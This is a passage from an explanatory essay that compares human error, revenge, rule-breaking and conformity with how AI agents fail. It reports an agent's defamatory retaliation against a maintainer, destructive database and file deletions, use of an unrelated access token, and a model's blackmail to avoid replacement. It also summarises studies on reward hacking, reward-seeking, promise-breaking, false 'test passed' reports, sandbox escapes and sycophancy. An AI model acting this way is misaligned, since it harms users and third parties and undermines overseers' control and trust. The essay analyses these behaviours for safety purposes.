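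In some cases the reported cause contradicts the agent's confession. An agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's home directory and wrote "Sorry, typo". According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent had believed the directory was a temporary backup. Deleting a directory because of a false belief about what it contains is a mistake in Reason's terms, whereas a typo is a slip, so more careful typing would not have prevented the deletion.

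Investigators can learn more from an agent's actions than from its apology. In September 2026 a Claude agent deleted more than 48,000 of a developer's working files in under two minutes, then wrote that it had broken something. The message was correct and useful as a warning, but it didn't explain the cause. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), 614 folders in a test copy were pointers to the original files. The agent didn't recognise them as pointers, so it deleted the originals when it cleaned up the copy.

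A claim that an agent panicked needs a stronger test. Investigators could restore the agent's context to the moment before the accident and run it many times, as Anthropic did with the destructive coding sessions. In Lemkin's case, half the runs could include the empty query results and half normal ones. If the agent deleted the database about equally often in both, the empty results did not cause the deletion, regardless of what the agent wrote about them.

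### Stress training and calming

People can learn to work under stress. Stress inoculation training teaches them how stress affects them, has them practise ways of coping, and then raises the pressure in steps. A 1996 meta-analysis of 37 studies by Saunders, Driskell and colleagues found that the training reduced anxiety and improved performance. Pilots practise handling engine failures in simulators for similar reasons. Fear reduces the attention people have available, so it helps to have practised the right response until it takes less attention.

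*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested nine models by repeatedly rejecting their answers to puzzles and questions. Gemma and Gemini models often responded with despair or self-criticism. After eight turns on impossible puzzles, more than 70 percent of Gemma 27B's conversations contained strongly negative language, compared with less than 1 percent for models from other families.

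Reassurance in the prompt helped only partly. Gemma was told that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible also counted as a win. This cut its average frustration in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2 on a ten-point scale, but 10.5 percent of responses were still highly frustrated. Training worked far better. The researchers trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses to the same puzzles, teaching it to prefer the calm ones. Highly frustrated responses fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, including on other kinds of questions, and the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning did not fall.

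This shows that developers can train a model to sound calm under pressure, but not that the model will act more safely, since Soligo and colleagues measured language and not cheating or deletions. Anthropic warns that training a model to hide emotional language could leave the internal representations in place. Soligo and colleagues, however, found that their training also reduced signs of negative emotion inside Gemma, though they still recommend preventing the instability earlier in training.

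Steering can also go too far. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted twice as much task badness, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed right after receiving a failing result. The ordinary version of the task didn't reveal this problem because the model passed the test there.

### Desperation and panic compared

Desperation after repeated failure is the strongest candidate for an inherited failure mode. People and models may both cheat when an honest solution seems out of reach, and there is good evidence that the cause is partly human text. Anthropic reports that the emotion vectors come from pretraining and that post-training changes how strongly they respond. Soligo and colleagues found that Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress before post-training, which then increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other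 two.

Panic in the narrower sense remains unproven. Most of the experiments involve failures that build up over many turns rather than sudden danger. Blackmail is a considered plan, and an agent can cheat while reasoning methodically. The behaviour Google observed is the closest match to that of the TransAsia crew, but nobody has shown that the danger caused it or that any emotion vector was involved.

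The remedies for people and agents only partly overlap. Having a person practice under pressure resembles training a model on calm responses, but a person who becomes calmer usually still understands that things are going wrong, whereas a steered model may not. Instructors also teach pilots to pause before acting on an alarm so they can check the instruments. Waiting doesn't help an agent, but extra reasoning can. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was generally less likely to act destructively when it reasoned first, so a scaffold could require the agent to write down what a command will delete before running it.

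## Do agents take revenge?

Revenge means harming someone because of a past wrong. The same act can have three other motives: self-protection, to stop a current or imminent harm; pressure, to change a decision; and strategic punishment, to deter future wrongs.

The best evidence of revenge is harm that brings no benefit to whoever causes it. Suppose a client refuses to pay a web designer, who then takes the client's site offline. This is self-protection if the site was leaking the designer's bank details, pressure if the designer would restore the site on payment, and strategic punishment if the designer wants other clients to hear about it. But if the client has already gone bankrupt and the designer tells nobody, revenge is the only motive left. By this standard, Claude's blackmail of the executive who planned to replace it was not revenge, because Claude stood to gain from it.

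People take revenge at their own expense. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, both get nothing. Even when strangers play only once, people reject offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time. They reject the same offers less often when the offers come from a computer, which suggests that they want to punish someone they blame.

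Resentment also matters at work. The psychologist Jerald Greenberg (1990) studied two factories that cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks. Employees at both stole more, but the increase was larger where managers had explained the cut only briefly. Both groups had lost the same share of their pay, so the need for money can't explain the difference.

### Arkin's case for robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought machines could avoid this failure. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he didn't claim they would be perfect. His argument has three main premises.

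1. Fear, anger and the wish for vengeance cause some war crimes. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.
2. A robot need not have these emotions or protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target.
3. A robot can distinguish fighters from civilians, and apply the law, well enough to benefit from its lack of emotion.

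The first premise, about people, is well supported. Critics of autonomous weapons mostly attack the third, which depends on sensors and on how much judgement the law requires.

The second premise depends on how engineers build the machine. Arkin had in mind robots whose designers decide which emotions, if any, to give them. He proposed an artificial form of guilt, a number that rises when an attack does more damage than expected and gradually disables the robot's weapons. A language model instead learns its emotion concepts from text full of insults and revenge, and strengthening Claude's "anger" vector changed its behaviour. A model might feel nothing, as Arkin's premise requires, and still do what an angry person would do.

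Arkin wanted a separate component, the "ethical governor", to block any lethal action that the rules forbid. This safeguard can work whatever led the robot to propose the action, so it does not depend on the second premise.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The change replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three files. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request and later described the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of several posts. The project required a human who understood the code to be involved in every contribution. Shambaugh adds that the maintainers had reserved this task for new programmers to practice on.

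The agent then researched Shambaugh. Its log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), includes search commands labelled "Research the target" and a section headed "Counterattack". The agent found that the project had accepted at least seven performance improvements from Shambaugh. One had made code 25 percent faster. The agent had measured its own improvement at 36 percent, and it called this hypocrisy.

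The agent published a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and claimed that he felt threatened by AI. According to The Shamblog, the post presented invented details as fact, and the agent had searched the web for his personal information. The agent linked to the post from the closed request and wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" in a comment that Willison quotes.

The agent later apologised, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent. The maintainers eventually decided that the speed gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change anyway.

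Within days the agent's operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, blog often and deal with replies itself. A typical message was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and said they told the agent afterwards only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". The operator had switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which model wrote the post.

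OpenClaw stores an agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and can edit. The Shamblog reproduces the operator's copy. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and champion free speech, as well as the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." It also included "Don't be an asshole", and nothing in it called for attacks on anyone. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added.

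### Retaliation, pressure or a role

A person may have been behind the attack. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 percent, the chance that an operator ordered or approved the post at 20 percent, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5 percent. Activity records in The Shamblog show that the account worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could still have ordered the attack with a single message.

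If the agent did act alone, its log contains evidence of both retaliation and pressure. The word "Counterattack" and the advice to "fight back" suggest retaliation, and the claims about Shambaugh's insecurity had nothing to do with the quality of the code. But the agent's next steps were to watch for his response and consider appealing to the other maintainers. It had also put the link where people could still reverse the decision. Shambaugh himself thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. Pressure was probably at least part of the purpose, and because the agent still had something to gain, the case can't establish that it acted out of revenge.

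A third reading is that the agent was playing a role. This explains where the behaviour came from, so it is compatible with either purpose. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh told Weiss that the file had defined a very human personality, and that the internet has many examples of such people lashing out. This fits the way models fill in a character from what they have learned about people. The post follows the style of an online quarrel, with lines such as "Let that sink in."

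The role is the best-supported of the three explanations, but it rests on a file that no outsider has verified. It is also unclear how often agents with similar files behave this way. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents (Matias, 2026).

### Retaliation in repeated games

Researchers can study retaliation under more controlled conditions with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

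When the same players meet repeatedly, retaliation can be profitable. Suppose a player will defect forever after a single betrayal, and the game continues after each round with probability δ. A selfish opponent does at least as well by cooperating if:

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the expected total from lasting cooperation. The right side is 5 points for one betrayal followed by 1 point in every later round. The condition holds when δ is at least 0.5. If the game has a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round, cooperation is worth 12 points and betrayal 8. At 25 percent, cooperation is worth 4 points and betrayal 5.33, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters betrayal. A player with no feelings may therefore have good reason to retaliate when the game is likely to continue.

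Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments that differed in the chance of another round. Google's Gemini models retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this lost them many points, and Claude 3 Haiku was the most likely to cooperate again after a betrayal. In one explanation of its choice, Gemini used the opponent's past defections to predict its next move and noted that the game might soon end. Gemini was trying to maximise its points and expressed no wish to punish.

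*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a study of 25 models, provides more recent figures. The table shows how often a model cooperated in the round after its opponent cooperated or defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
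| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Most of these models almost never cooperated in the round right after an opponent defected. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated with anyone, so its defections were not retaliation. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after an opponent defected.

These percentages don't establish that the Gemini 3 models hold grudges, although Affonso classes them as "grudge-holders". A player who copies the opponent's last move would also score 100 and 0 percent, but would forgive as soon as the opponent cooperated again. The figures also pool different opponents, including programs that always defect, and defecting against those is self-protection. To identify a grudge, researchers would have to look at rounds in which an opponent that had betrayed the model was cooperating again. The results for the strongest models also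 rest on one trial per combination of game and opponent.

How often a model cooperates depends heavily on its maker and version. Overall cooperation in Affonso's study ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 percent for people in one-round games. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3. Among OpenAI's smallest models, it fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano. A company that switches models may therefore get an agent that treats its business partners quite differently.

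The history in the prompt also affects cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the prompt included. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time with two past rounds in its prompt and 20.6 percent with 80. Replacing the history with invented records of cooperation of the same length largely restored cooperation, so the main cause was the history's content rather than its length.

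Liu and colleagues attribute the decline more to a loss of forward-looking reasoning than to growing suspicion, although suspicious language also rose in their word counts. To test this, they trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points, depending on the game. Asking models to decide without writing out their reasoning often made the decline smaller, so telling an agent to think harder about a dispute could make it less forgiving.

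None of these results demonstrates revenge, because defecting in a prisoner's dilemma always earns more in the current round. The ultimatum game is a better test, since a player who rejects an offer gives up money. Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the sum, close to the human average of 40 percent. But a model that makes fair offers may or may not pay to punish an unfair offer.

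### Applying the four checks

The Rathbun case matches human retaliation in both trigger and behaviour, since a rejection that seemed unfair led to a public attack on the person responsible. The agent probably learned this from human text, and a character file instructing it to stand its ground probably reinforced it. That would make the failure inherited, but one poorly documented case is weak evidence. Much of the retaliation in games looks different. Agents can retaliate out of selfish calculation, and they can defect more after a long record of defections, much as models made further errors after a history of wrong sums.

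The remedies for people and agents overlap only in part. Greenberg's factory study suggests that a careful explanation reduces retaliation by people. Shambaugh also explained his decision to the agent, and it apologised, but the operator's advice to be more professional may have prompted the apology. An agent's operator can also rewrite its character file or require approval before it posts anything online. Like Arkin's governor, approval would stop a hostile post whatever the reason for it.

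### What a lasting grudge would require

A person can hold a grudge for years without writing anything down, but an agent that starts each session with a fresh context window could carry one into later sessions only if several things went wrong in turn.

1. The agent records the wrong and who committed it in a file that lasts between sessions.
2. The scaffold puts that record back into the context when the person appears again.
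3. The model treats the record as a reason to harm the person.
4. It does so even if the person now cooperates and the harm brings no benefit.

MJ Rathbun had the first of these, because its blog and memory files persisted between sessions, and it planned to document future incidents. There is no sign that it went further, and Shambaugh reports no other attacks. The experiments with longer histories come closer to the third step, but the opponents were often still defecting.

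A file keeps its account of a quarrel word for word until someone changes it, whereas people's memories usually blur with time. A different model can also take up the quarrel from the file, as might have happened when Rathbun's operator switched providers. A published attack could spread the quarrel further, and Shambaugh worried that a chatbot reviewing a future job application would find the post and repeat its accusations.

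The wording of an agent's notes may therefore matter as much as how long it keeps them. An agent that starts its next session by reading "Request closed because the task was reserved for new programmers" can choose a better task, while one that reads "Closed by a gatekeeper who feels threatened by AI" has an opponent to fight. Deleting or correcting the second note would probably end the grudge at once, if no other copy remained.

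## Do agents cut corners and break rules?

Unlike revenge, most violations at work are attempts to get the job done. Some are routine. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, a guide from the Irish safety regulator HSA, gives the example of driving above the speed limit. Others are situational, as when a worker leaves off protective equipment because it is uncomfortable to wear in a particular work area. Optimising violations bring the person something unrelated to the job, such as the excitement of racing a forklift across an empty warehouse.

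Production pressure is one common reason people cut corners, and HSA lists unrealistic workloads and targets among the causes. Rules that fit the work badly are another. *Bending the rules* (2016) links routine violations to poor procedures, and situational violations to special cases that the procedures barely cover. Weak enforcement keeps the habit going, because a worker who skips a check, saves ten minutes and hears nothing about it learns that the shortcut works.

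### How training can reward a shortcut

A model can learn the same lesson through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If a shortcut scores as well as real work, training reinforces it too. Satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

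Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a number is prime. The grader runs four tests: the function should return True for 7 and 11, and False for 8 and 12. The model submits this:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n in (7, 11)
```

The code passes every test, but it will report that 13 is not prime.

Now suppose the model faces many harder tasks, on which honest attempts pass with probability h. A shortcut always passes unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability c. In a simplified version of training, each approach becomes more common in proportion to its average score:

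new odds of a shortcut = old odds × (1 − c) / h

If honest attempts pass 60 percent of the time and the grader never catches shortcuts, a shortcut used in 1 percent of attempts at first will be used in just over half after nine rounds of training. Shortcuts become rarer only if the grader catches more than 40 percent of them, or more than 90 percent if honest attempts pass only 10 percent of the time. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also need a better grader for harder tasks.

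Employees do something similar when they meet a target but miss its purpose. In 2016, US regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million because employees had opened accounts that customers never asked for. The bank wanted customers to use more of its services, but its sales targets counted accounts. The employees presumably understood that unwanted accounts didn't serve the bank's goal, but many feared for their jobs. A model's behavior may involve much less understanding. For example, it could learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without any reasoning about who scores the work.

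### Models that side with their grader

Some models consider what their grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like an honest one when the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

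1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, from an invented world in which the grader wants one thing and OpenAI's leadership, say, wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared how often each did what the grader supposedly wanted.

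The documents described only what each party preferred, so they gave the models no AI behaviour to imitate. Putting the beliefs in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might have recognised the prompt as a test. The researchers also needed two parties who disagreed, because when the documents gave only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it.

The main subjects were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those three, the results changed little over the run.

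In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty therefore caused the big difference, even though those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

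Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks until it cheated by editing the test files. On one style choice, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader, but weaker evidence about how often released models do so. They cover one training run of one model family, and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. A small difference does not prove that a model is indifferent to its grader, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

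### More access than the job needs

Agents can also cut corners by using more access than a task requires. For example, an agent only needs to read a calendar to answer a question about tomorrow's meetings. A tool that opens the whole workspace would also work, but it would expose emails and files if something went wrong. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for granting or using only the access a task needs.

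*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers three tools with limited access and three with broader access, and any of the six can do the job. The limited tools sometimes return a temporary fault unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. An agent fails if it uses a broader tool within five turns while a limited one remains untried.

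Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30 percent of tasks, and Qwen3-8B failed most often, at 64.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. Agents were especially likely to take administrator rights or bypass a safety check, and less likely to extend an action to more users or systems than the task involved.

GPT-5.2 mostly chose a broader tool after running into the temporary faults. It chose one straight away in only 5 tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. If the first tool had always worked, GPT-5.2's failure rate would probably have been about 1 percent instead of nearly 10. Yang and colleagues suggest that the faults make agents doubt whether the limited tools can do the job, which is plausible, though the experiment didn't measure doubt.

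It is debatable whether this counts as rule-breaking. In the basic version of the test, the agent is allowed to use all six tools, and an employee whose ordinary login had failed twice might also try the administrator's. It is more clearly rule-breaking when the system prompt tells the agent to prefer limited tools and retry them first. Yang and colleagues found that such a prompt reduced failures but became less effective once tools began to fail.

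A later study, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), also found only a small benefit from a prompt. The table compares the prompt with two kinds of training that Yang and colleagues tried.

| Remedy | Model | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about privilege | Base model in the later study | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Ministral-8B | 68.8% | 62.5% |
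| Training to refuse harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Training to prefer limited tools | Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 27.0% |

Refusal training made Qwen2.5-7B much safer on openly harmful requests, but the model also chose broad tools more often. Refusal training evidently doesn't teach a model to carry out legitimate tasks carefully.

ToolPrivBench puts agents under pressure with faults rather than deadlines, so it doesn't show how they respond to a shortage of time. Tasks with no honest solution are a more extreme case of repeated failure, and desperation makes agents more likely to cheat on them. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 percent when instructed not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent without the instruction and 37.5 percent with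 it. When the impossible tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, the instruction seems to have made Opus 4.6 cheat more often, on 31.6 percent of tasks compared with 24 percent without it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence of events:

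1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It searched for an access token, which works like a key, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway a deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation.
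5. The volume contained the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they disappeared too. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, a few days after the deletion.

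Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts Crane on two points. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, but that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. He also says that the request only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies off site for disasters. Both men have an interest in where the blame falls, but they agree on what the agent did.

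| Part of the system | What went wrong | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It took a token meant for another purpose and deleted storage that nobody had asked it to delete | Asking first, or checking what the volume contained |
| Permissions | A token for managing domains gave access to the whole account, and deletion was immediate | A narrower token, or the 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had |
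| Backups | The request that deleted the data also removed or hid the backups | A copy that the same request couldn't reach |

The faults in permissions and backups existed before the agent, and a tired engineer could have caused the same loss with one wrong command. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests like the agent's and now also delays backup deletion.

The agent's own part combines a mistake with a violation. When asked to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging; if so, it acted on a false belief. But using a key from an unrelated file was wrong whatever the volume contained. The agent also quoted its rule against destructive commands, which was written about git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume violated the rule's purpose but not its wording, because the rule, like written procedures at work,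 didn't cover every case.

### Applying the four checks

Some of the triggers for rule-breaking are the same in people and agents. Agents that take broader access after a fault, or cheat when no honest solution exists, behave much like people committing situational violations. Reward hacking resembles a routine violation, because the shortcut becomes normal when nobody penalises it. None of these studies found an agent that broke a rule for fun, as people sometimes do.

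Agents cut corners and break rules much as people do, and apparently with the same aim. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, when the company monitored its own use of the model, fewer than 0.01 percent of outputs showed it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model did this to complete the user's task. According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape from its sandbox (a closed test environment) in controlled tests.

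Reward hacking is a look-alike of human corner-cutting, with much the same incentives but a different cause. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned a boat-racing game from the score alone, without any human text. It drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. A badly chosen score is therefore enough to produce the failure. Models may also pick up shortcuts from what people write, but the growth of reward-seeking during o3's training suggests that the grader is the main cause. The cause of excess privilege is still unknown. Running ToolPrivBench on a model before and after each stage of its training would help to identify it.

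Some remedies work for both people and agents. HSE recommends designing violations out, and a token that can only manage domains does this for an agent. Better detection also helps, but if developers penalise only the cheating they catch, a model may learn what the grader checks instead of learning not to cheat.

### Fear of punishment and pride in craft

A technician who finds a master key in a drawer will usually leave it there. Some fear losing their job, and others think a good technician wouldn't use it. Employers rely on both motives where locks are imperfect.

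An agent has no job to lose. A low score during training changes the model, but the model doesn't remember it as a threat, as a worker might. The nearest equivalent to fear is reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed agent as a kind of grader, so a reward-seeking agent may behave well if it believes that a monitor is checking for honesty. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it held that kind of belief. But this good behaviour may disappear when the agent thinks that nobody is checking, or that the monitor checks only results.

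The equivalent of pride in a model would be a disposition to work carefully whether or not anyone scores the work. Developers try to train this, but they can't confirm it by watching the model in situations where careful work also scores well. For example, the Qwen3 models that learned to prefer limited tools may have acquired a lasting habit of restraint, or they may have learned what the grader rewarded. Researchers could train two copies of such a model to hold opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards restraint. If both copies still avoided the broader tools, their restraint would not depend on those beliefs.

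## Do agents give in to users, authorities and peers?

An agent can fail by going along with people too readily. Human workers do this when they tell customers or bosses what they want to hear, obey a superior who is wrong, or follow a mistaken group. Psychologists have known since about 1970, for instance, that people pass on bad news less readily than good news.

People can defer to authority even when lives are at risk. In March 1977, a KLM captain began to take off from Tenerife in fog without clearance. The flight engineer asked whether a Pan Am plane had left the runway. The captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, firmly said it had, and neither the engineer nor the co-pilot objected again. The planes collided, killing 583 people. In Stanley Milgram's first obedience experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 people gave what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts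 because an experimenter told them to go on.

In 1951, Solomon Asch tested whether a group could sway one person's answers. Eight people each said which of three lines matched another in length. Seven were actors, who gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the rounds. In those rounds, the real participants answered wrongly about 32 percent of the time, although 26 percent of them never did. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives error rates of 2.8 percent against one actor, 12.8 percent against two and 33.3 percent against three, with little increase in larger groups. One ally who gave the right answer cut the rate to 5.5 percent.

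Psychologists call it informational influence when people follow a group because the others may know better, and normative influence when they follow it to avoid standing out.

### Training on approval

A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A model can learn sycophancy, like other shortcuts, if its grader rewards agreement. The grader here is usually a second model that developers train to predict how people would rate each reply.

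People seem to prefer agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. Sycophantic replies left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. Yet participants rated these replies as better and trusted the model more.

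Developers reward accuracy too, so the outcome depends on the weights. Suppose training scores each reply like this:

score = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval

Honest criticism of a bad business plan scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while praise scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has a weight w of 0.2 and accuracy has the rest, criticism scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.50. If w is 0.6, praise scores higher, 0.70 to 0.62, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

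Something like this may have happened with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

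OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Its responses also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

Some expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. User approval had probably helped cause the sycophancy, and it then helped hide the problem, because a trial that measures whether people like a model can't detect flattery they enjoy.

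### When users push back

In an older test cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), ten models changed an average of 46 percent of their answers when asked whether they were sure. A changed answer isn't always a failure, since the first one may have been wrong.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separated the two cases in eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by replaying the same conversations with and without one line of pushback. The table shows how much that line raised the share of changed verdicts on 240 moral questions, in percentage points.

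| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly doubts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model that keeps its answer when a user doubts it may therefore still change it when a user states an opinion. Neither kind of pressure measurably changed Claude Opus 5's answers. A mildly worded opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers had varied than on questions it always answered the same way.

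Arithmetic problems have right answers, so they show whether a changed answer is an improvement. Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15 percent of its replies. Under most kinds of polite pushback, it did so in 70 to 91 percent, and at least 84 percent of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing work, and when users stated an opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A test that only counts changed answers would treat the two models alike, even though Sonnet was responding sensibly to pushback by checking its work.

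Longer conversations give users more chances to insist. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) put eight recent models through 390 conversations in which a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. The share of conversations in which a model was sycophantic ranged from 26 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27 percent. These rates are high partly because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed.

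About 94 percent of the failures came after the first reply. If they had been spread evenly across the five replies, 80 percent would have, so sycophancy did build up. But the simulated users also added new arguments and pressure as they went, so the length of the conversation may not be the cause. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), stating a user's opinion over several rounds changed more answers than stating it once, in all three models tested.

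### When the user has a bad plan

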